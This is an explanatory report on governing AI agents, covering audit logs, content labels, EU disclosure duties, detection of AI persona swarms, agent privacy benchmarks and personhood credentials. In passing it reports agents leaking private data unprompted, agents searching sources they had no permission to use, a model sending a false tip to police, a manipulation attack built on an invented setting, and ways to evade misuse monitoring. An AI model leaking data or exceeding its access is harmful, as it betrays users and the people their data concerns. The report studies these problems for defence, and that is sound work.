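H is a function that turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint, and changing a single digit of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. If someone changes the account number in entry 40 of a 100-entry log, the stored fingerprint for that entry no longer matches, and the forger has to recalculate it and the 60 that follow. Someone who controls the whole log could do this in an instant. The software should therefore send the latest fingerprint every hour to an outsider, perhaps the owner's accountant. A rewritten or shortened log would then conflict with the fingerprints the accountant holds.

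This protects entries after the software writes them, but it can't show that they were true or complete. A criminal who runs their own agent can keep a false log or none at all. An investigator then has to rely on records the criminal doesn't control, such as those of the bank, the mail server and the websites the agent visited. If a thief uses the owner's stolen login, even an intact log may point to the wrong person.

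Someone also has to read the log. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. In the Index, 10 of the 30 agents showed users a detailed record of actions and the reasoning behind them, and 6 showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit.

Making more of an agent's activity visible doesn't always improve security. In Google DeepMind's tests, attackers did slightly better against Gemini 4 Argon when they could read its reasoning. An assistant's reasoning should be visible to its owner but not to a stranger who emails the assistant.

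### Labels and provenance records

Labels identify what an agent produced, which matters when a picture or article is shared far from where the agent first posted it. The European Commission's *Guidelines and Code of Practice on transparent AI systems* lists several techniques. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as small regularities in an image's pixels or a text's choice of words, which a detector can find. Metadata is information attached to the file. A provenance record shows where content came from and what was done to it, and a signature can protect it against later changes. A company can also keep fingerprints of everything its model generates and compare a suspicious file with them.

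Only 3 of the 30 agents in the Index supported watermarking of generated media. The Index counts both SynthID, Google's watermark, and C2PA, a standard for signed provenance records, as watermarking.

These marks are easy to lose. A screenshot drops the metadata, though it may keep a watermark in the image, and rewording a text weakens its watermark. The EU's code of practice therefore asks AI companies for several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). But someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out all of these marks.

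A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that something is genuine. If half the pictures on a website are AI-generated and 60% of those still have a readable mark, an unmarked picture has about a 29% chance of being AI-generated (0.2 ÷ 0.7). If deceivers strip so many marks that only 5% of the AI-generated pictures still have a readable one, the chance is about 49%, and a viewer learns almost nothing from a missing mark. Labels could help deceivers if people assume that anything unlabelled is real.

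Attackers can also forge marks. They might add an AI label to a real photograph to discredit it, or use a newspaper's stolen signing key to make a fake look like the paper's own work. Even a genuine signature shows only who vouches for the content. The Pravda network could correctly sign all its articles, and they would still be false. Signatures are more useful for helping readers reject imitations of a news organisation, provided that readers or their agents check them.

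### Disclosure duties under Article 50 and elsewhere

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires some of this. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, from deployers, which use them professionally. The table is based on the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from | Some exceptions |
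|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Provider | August 2, 2026 | Cases where it is obvious |
| Mark generated or altered audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it | Provider | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026, for systems on the market before August 2 | Help with standard editing, source code, output that only machines process |
| Tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | August 2, 2026 | Lawful crime detection |
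| Label deepfakes | Deployer | August 2, 2026 | Lighter disclosure for art and satire |
| Label text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | August 2, 2026 | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility |

All of these duties now apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave older systems the extra four months and postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

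The Commission's guidelines apply the first duty to agents. According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*, an agent that can interact with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts, even when several agents work together. If the provider can't predict such contact, it must design the agent to disclose this whenever contact is reasonably likely. An assistant that phones a supplier would have to say it is an AI acting for the business owner, but the duty wouldn't apply if it exchanged messages only with the supplier's billing agent. The guidelines aren't binding, but in *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, William Fry expects them to shape enforcement from the start.

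In the warehouse dispute, posts about a planning decision would probably count as text on a matter of public interest. The firm running the 20 accounts would have to label them, unless a person had reviewed their substance, not just their spelling, and someone took editorial responsibility. A firm paid to deceive residents won't label its posts, so the duty matters mainly as grounds for a fine once somebody exposes the campaign.

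The labelling duty has other gaps. Someone who ran the same accounts as a private hobby wouldn't count as a deployer, and neither would a forum that only hosts the posts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) only encourage platforms to preserve marks. Even if a provider marked an image correctly, the AI Act would therefore allow a platform to remove the mark during upload.

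Enforcement has barely begun. *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Poland's AI office, the first national enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, started work on October 28. Common technical standards for marking are still being prepared, so companies must comply before they know exactly which methods regulators will expect.

China gives platforms a larger role. Its labelling measures, which took effect in September 2025, require visible labels as well as hidden marks in a file's metadata, and platforms have to check uploads for those marks.

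The United States has no comprehensive federal equivalent. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* explains that California and several other states require operators of automated accounts to disclose that the accounts are automated. In January 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A federal law would have to respect the First Amendment's strong protection of anonymous political speech.

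### Incident reports and safety results

A good incident report covers what an agent did, what access it had, why it went wrong, how long the problem went unnoticed and what the developer changed, so that other developers can look for the same flaw in their own products. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but a false tip that police never investigated would probably not be serious enough.

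Developers voluntarily publish little about the safety of their agents. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information on outside testing. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had safety documents about the agent itself. Tests of the underlying model are a poor substitute, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

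Companies can also choose to disclose only favorable information. They had published capability scores for nine agents, often without comparable safety results. HubSpot named an outside firm that had tested its agents' security, but gave no methods or results. Staufer and colleagues describe this pattern as a weaker form of "safety-washing". Responsibility is also split, because the company that supplies an agent platform may not see how a customer uses it, and the customer can't inspect the model.

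A company that discloses more about safety can look worse. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, and it was also one of eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. Moonshot AI's agent had information in only one category and no known incidents. People find more problems in products they examine closely, so the lack of known incidents doesn't show that Moonshot's agent was safer. Regulators could reduce this disadvantage for companies that disclose more by requiring the same reports from everyone.

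Attackers don't disclose their own operations, so the public depends on other sources. Anthropic and OpenAI publish threat reports on cases they select, and leaks can reveal operations that no AI company has reported. The Regulatory Review describes documents leaked in September 2025 from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, about a network of AI personas that profiled its targets and adapted its messages to them. One file indicated that 117 members of the US Congress had been targeted. Labels or signed identifiers would not have revealed the network, because its operator wanted the personas to look human.

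### Detecting coordination and the AI Influence Observatory

When an operator refuses every form of identification, the remaining option is to look for coordination by comparing how accounts behave, regardless of the opinions they post. Checking whether a single post is false, abusive or written by AI may not expose a fake account. The fake retired teacher's remark that the town needs jobs may be neither false nor abusive, and an honest resident could also have used AI to write it.

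Suppose each of 1,000 forum members re-shares 10 of the same 100 posts, chosen at random. Any two members will have one post in common on average, and the chance that they have six or more in common is only about 1 in 31,000. But 1,000 members form 499,500 pairs, so about 16 pairs would overlap that much by luck alone, which makes such an overlap weaker evidence against a pair than the 1 in 31,000 figure suggests.

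Real people don't choose what to re-share at random either. Members of a residents' group may re-share the same posts because they read the same newsletter. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, agents that shared a goal amplified each other heavily without knowing who their teammates were, and sincere supporters of a cause may do the same. A forum that banned accounts for these patterns would remove some of its most active citizens.

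Schroeder and colleagues favour detecting coordination because platforms can do it without deciding what is true. They acknowledge that attackers will train swarms to imitate genuine grassroots campaigns, but accounts that rarely re-share each other's posts are less able to make an opinion look popular. Detection is meant to make manipulation harder, not to catch every swarm.

They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, civil-society groups and international institutions. It would collect narrowly defined, privacy-preserving data and combine them with evidence from journalists and whistleblowers. Vetted researchers could analyse the data in a controlled environment. An impartial international body would investigate severe cross-border cases and publish verified reports, which national regulators could use when imposing penalties.

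An AI company may see a customer ask for comments from 20 invented neighbours but not where the customer posts them, while the forum's operators see only the comments. The proposed observatory could let an investigator compare the two records and connect them. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to give vetted researchers access to data, but The Regulatory Review notes that no US framework does. The observatory would still depend on companies supplying data honestly, and it would have little data on a swarm that runs on the operator's own computers.

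Openness also helps attackers. If the forum announces that it flags pairs with six shared posts, the operator can stop at five. But keeping the whole method secret would be unfair to people the forum wrongly accuses, because they couldn't challenge the evidence. A reasonable compromise is to publish error rates, let independent auditors examine the exact rules, and show each accused person the evidence against them. An operator could still get some clues by having an account flagged on purpose and reading the explanation.

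Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could report legitimate opponents as fake, and that hijackers can take over verified accounts. They want companies that flag an account for suspected coordination to disclose this promptly, but also to allow for mistakes. Those aims conflict just before a vote, because a warning delayed until after an appeal may come too late, while a mistaken warning could silence a real campaign. Temporarily reducing an account's reach while a person quickly reviews it would do less damage than a public accusation.

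Governments could misuse these measures. Schroeder and colleagues note that politicians are often among the main sources of misleading information and could use badly designed rules to punish selected platforms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on Mali and Ethiopia, recommends regional monitoring of influence operations in Africa and describes organised, state-led information campaigns in Ethiopia. A monitor that reported to the Ethiopian government would have to investigate that same government, which is a good reason to spread the work across several countries and keep the evidence open to outside researchers.

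## Protecting privacy while agents handle data and people prove they are human

The business owner's assistant can read bills, doctors' letters and disputes with suppliers, and it may pass some of this information to the wrong person even if nobody attacks it.

### How agents leak data without an attacker

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recruiting coordinator who asks an agent to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, searches the coordinator's email and documents, finds a sensitive background check and includes it in the update. Nobody had hidden instructions in the emails or documents, and the coordinator hadn't asked for the background check.

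An agent that searches an inbox for one fact receives whole emails, so it usually holds far more data than its task needs. It then has to infer what each recipient should see, often with little information about how the people involved are related. Because it works by writing to tools, it can put a private fact in a support ticket or calendar entry that the user never reads, even when its final answer looks harmless.

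The coordinator had good reason to see the background check and the manager didn't, so a list of secret facts wouldn't solve this. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity treats privacy as information flow that fits the norms of its setting. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists five features that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information is passed, such as confidentiality. Changing any one of these can make a proper disclosure improper.

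Suppose the owner asks the assistant to book a medical appointment about a rash, enter it in a calendar the staff can see, and pay a deposit. The table shows what each recipient needs.

| Fact | Clinic | Shared calendar | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's name | Yes | Already there | Yes |
| Phone number | Yes | No | No |
| Symptoms | Yes | No | No |
| Time of the appointment | Yes | Yes, marked "busy" | No |
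| Clinic's name | Already known | No | Yes, as the payee |
| Card details | No | No | Yes |

Even if the assistant gets all of this right, the payment service learns something about the owner's health if the clinic's name includes its speciality. The right entries also depend on facts the assistant may not know, such as who can open the calendar.

*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses tables like this one to score agents. It records everything an agent sends to each tool and counts a leak whenever a fact reaches a tool that doesn't need it.

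### Tests of what agents disclose

In an early study that included an attacker, *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) gave agents the profile of an invented user and had a third party ask for facts that the task didn't require. An agent running on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of those facts when the questions were plain, but 45% when the third party changed the apparent setting, for example by claiming to need the data to save Earth from an alien invasion.

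The proposed defense, AirGapAgent, uses two models. The first receives the user's request and whole profile, and selects the facts the task needs before any conversation begins. The second handles the conversation with the third party and receives only those facts, so no story can make it reveal the rest. This design protected 97% of the private facts under the same attack.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents follow data minimisation when there is no attacker. Under this principle, an agent should use sensitive information only if its task requires it. Agents carried out 246 tasks on working copies of Reddit, a shopping site and the programming site GitLab. Each agent received a chat, email or note containing both what it needed and something private that it didn't, such as a remark about a divorce.

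The agents leaked in 10% to 46% of tasks, depending on the model, mostly when they had to write at length. At least one agent leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, but in only 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. Adding privacy instructions and worked examples reduced leak rates to between 6% and 18%, while task completion fell by 2 to 6 percentage points.

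Asking another model to filter the material first worked poorly, although a similar step had worked in AirGapAgent. The results may differ because AirGapAgent's profiles were lists of labelled facts, while the private remarks in AgentDAM were buried in conversation, as they would be in a real inbox.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues also conclude that asking a model whether it would share something makes it look more careful than it is. But their comparison appears to use task-completion scores in place of privacy scores, and the correct figures are mixed. GPT-4o mini objected to sharing in 89% of cases but kept the information private in only 54%. Both Llama models protected privacy better when acting than their answers suggested. *PrivacyFlow* separately objects that AgentDAM counts any use of the sensitive data as a leak, whoever receives it. AgentDAM therefore tests minimisation more than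 contextual integrity.

Newer agents are better at their tasks but still share too much. The nine agents that Hu and colleagues tested in June 2026 scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing business tasks. When a private fact didn't belong in a support ticket, they still included it 51% of the time, compared with 35% for notes used to hand work to another team. Tickets and notes have free-text boxes, which can lead an agent to explain the background.

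In October, Guo and colleagues published results for 12 agents on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. The agents completed at least 93% of the tasks. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. The leak rate also depended on the surrounding software, rising to 43.6% for Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw.

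These rates come from a stress test and are a poor guide to how often agents leak information in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked information, and they worded the requests to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. The differences between types of information are probably more useful. On average, the agents leaked 17% of credit card details and 29% of US social security numbers, but 77% of booking details and 85% of personal preferences. They seem to have learned to protect data that look sensitive in any context, but are much worse at recognizing when an ordinary fact is going to the wrong person.

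When each task was run five times, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked data at least once in 46% of tasks. If every run had an independent 32.5% chance of a leak, the figure would have been 86% (1 − 0.675⁵). Most of the leaks therefore recurred in the same tasks, which suggests that a company could find many of them by testing its routine requests in advance.

### What each protection covers

Data minimisation works better when software keeps unneeded data out of the agent's reach than when the agent is told to ignore them. *GapLeak* (2026) reports that when the permitted data lack something the task needs, agents search sources they have no permission to use, and a manipulated website can then get them to disclose what they have gathered. Instructions based on least privilege only partly reduced these disclosures, and the agents completed fewer tasks. Minimisation also does not protect information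 the recipient needs, such as a patient's rash, which a clinic has to know about but may store badly.

Local processing keeps data on the owner's own computer, away from the AI company. Ordinary internet encryption protects a message only on its way to the company. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) points out that the company may then log the text, keep it, train models on it or hand it over in legal proceedings. A local model avoids these risks, but it can still send the owner's symptoms to a shared calendar, and it may be weaker than a model in a data centre.

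Secure hardware, such as chips that certify the software they run, can stop the operator of a remote computer from reading data during processing, but the program that processes the data can still read all of it. *BioBind* (2026) compares two face checks for World ID, an identity project that also scans irises. One runs on the user's phone. In the other, which is still a draft, a program on a protected cloud computer processes the raw images. Users of the second check have to trust both the hardware and the program, which outsiders can't inspect.

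Differential privacy protects people whose data go into a statistic. It adds random noise, so that the result would look much the same whether or not any one person had contributed. Formally, a method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. Suppose an AI company wants to know how many of 10,000 owners used their assistants to book a medical appointment last month. Each assistant tosses a coin. On heads it reports the truth, and on tails it reports "yes" or "no" at random. An owner who made a booking has a 75% chance of a "yes" and one who didn't has a 25% chance, so the two probabilities differ by a factor of three and ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If 30% of the reports are "yes", the company can estimate that about 10% of owners made a booking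 (2 × (0.30 − 0.25)), but it cannot tell from any single report whether that owner did.

If the assistants add fresh noise to each monthly report, the company can gradually average it out and learn about individuals. Noise is also unsuitable for the booking itself, because the clinic needs the real phone number. Bagdasarian and colleagues similarly object that adding noise to each user's data regardless of context makes an agent less useful. In *Whistledown*, McMurray and Tirmazi (2025) combine noise with pseudonyms, which the user's device can substitute for real names before sending a prompt. They call the result "best-effort", which seems right, since a story can identify someone even without a name.

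### Proving that an account belongs to a person

In the warehouse dispute, real residents want to prove they are human without revealing anything else about themselves. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential for this purpose. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and nobody can use it to link that person's activity across websites.

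A resident enrols with an issuer, such as a state that offers a credential to everyone with a tax number. The issuer checks that she hasn't already received one, and her phone stores the credential. When she joins the town forum, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The phone also sends a pseudonym that it uses only for that forum. If she tries to open a second account there, the phone sends the same pseudonym, so the forum can refuse. The phone gives a different pseudonym to another website, so the two sites can't match her accounts through the credential, even with the issuer's help. They may still recognise her browser or network address.

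If the forum accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential, nobody can honestly open more than three accounts. The firm behind the 20 invented neighbours would need credentials from at least seven people, which is a nuisance for a campaign aimed at one town. A campaign with 9,000 personas would need 3,000 people, which is much harder to organise and keep secret. The forum can also ban a pseudonym, which stops its holder from returning under a new name.

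A credential doesn't show who writes the posts, because a resident can let an agent use her account. Adler and colleagues see this partly as a benefit. The business owner's assistant could use the owner's credential to show a supplier that it acts for a real person.

*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes a version built on the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer by December 2026. An issuer checks a person's wallet once per period and signs a fixed number of tokens without seeing them. The person's browser uses up one token to enter a website. The token shows the website only that someone with an official identity vouches for the visitor, and the issuer can't recognise it later.

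People can currently get around the limit on tokens, because the issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym from the user's wallet, and current wallets let users delete that pseudonym and get a new one. The tokens also don't give a website a lasting pseudonym for each visitor, so it can't recognise someone it has banned. Porcelli's preferred future design would fix both problems with one pseudonym per person and site, but no wallet supports it yet.

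### Exclusion, resale, coercion and dominant issuers

Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document. If issuers rely on such documents, these people could not use any service that requires a credential. Refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Even where credentials are optional, readers may start to dismiss anyone who lacks one. Having several issuers with different kinds of checks would help, as would keeping essential services open to people without credentials.

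Resale is harder to prevent. *zk-X509* (2026) notes that no cryptographic method can stop a willing holder from letting someone else use a credential. According to Porcelli, users of Idena, an earlier system that verified people with tests everyone took at the same time, rented out their keys. At a hypothetical price of $50 each, 20 credentials would cost the property company $1,000, which is trivial compared with the value of a warehouse. Ten thousand would cost $500,000. Regular renewal makes a sold credential less valuable, and a banned seller loses access to the forum. But *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) observes that limiting entry with such checks doesn't stop someone from concentrating influence afterwards, for instance by buying accounts that residents opened honestly.

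A proof of personhood also can't show whether its holder acted freely. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that World now sells employers a version of World ID that marks people on Zoom calls as human, and offers to install its iris scanners in their offices. An employee might find it hard to refuse a scan. Courts and regulators have already objected to milder pressure. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete biometric data after finding that it had obtained consent by handing out its cryptocurrency. That October, the Philippine privacy regulator reached a similar conclusion and ordered the project to stop.

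If most websites accept a single issuer, that issuer can shut a person out of much of the web, and it could also create credentials for people who don't exist. In Porcelli's design, a dishonest issuer can admit machines to any site that trusts it until that site removes it from its list. Adler and colleagues therefore recommend several issuers, although each additional one lets a person open more accounts. With ten issuers, two people could open ten accounts each and run all 20 invented neighbours.

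### When privacy hides misuse

The separate pseudonyms that keep websites from building a profile of a resident also help someone who runs fake accounts on several sites. If the forum bans one of those accounts, other sites can't use its pseudonym to find the rest. Investigators would have to look for similar posts or behaviour instead.

AI companies face the same conflict when they monitor their own services. To detect a break-in that is split into innocent-looking requests, a company has to store requests and compare them. Those records would also include the owner's messages to the clinic. Hackers could steal them, a court could demand them, and a government could use them for the kind of surveillance that agents already make cheaper.

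Several designs reduce the conflict, each at some cost to detection.

| Design | Misuse it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full records, deleted after a fixed time | Attacks spread over many requests | Exposes every customer until deletion |
| Automatic checks on the model's replies | Openly harmful help | Misses harm that depends on who is asking |
| Statistics with differential privacy | A rise in one kind of misuse | Can't show who is responsible |
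| A separate pseudonym for each site | Repeated abuse on one site | Can't connect abuse across sites |
| A log on the owner's computer, with fingerprints held by an outsider | A hijacked or mistaken agent | A dishonest owner can withhold it |

To detect conversations that might harm a user's mental health, *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) recommends checking only the AI's replies, testing the detector on artificial conversations so that staff don't routinely read real ones, encrypting the results and keeping them no longer than necessary. This approach only partly suits detecting crime, because the paper warns against using detections to judge particular users, which a company must do to ban a criminal.

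Keeping the log on the owner's computer works well for the email assistant, because an honest owner whose agent has been hijacked wants an investigation and can open the relevant part of the log. The AI company needs its own records in case a customer is dishonest.

It could still limit who reads them. Software could scan encrypted records inside protected hardware and release a conversation to staff only after an alarm. With the misuse classifier in the earlier example, staff would never see 99% of the requests. But nearly all the requests they did see would be innocent, and an innocent person may especially want to keep a request about a dangerous virus or a hacked account private.

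Waiting for several related alarms on one account would spare many of these people, but the company would have to keep records for longer. If it deletes them after 30 days, an attacker who takes one step every five weeks never has two steps on file at once. Keeping them for a year would catch that attacker, but it would also leave twelve times as much of everyone else's correspondence for a thief to steal. An outside auditor could check how often staff open records and how many of the people involved turn out to be innocent, which would give the company some evidence for deciding how long to keep them.
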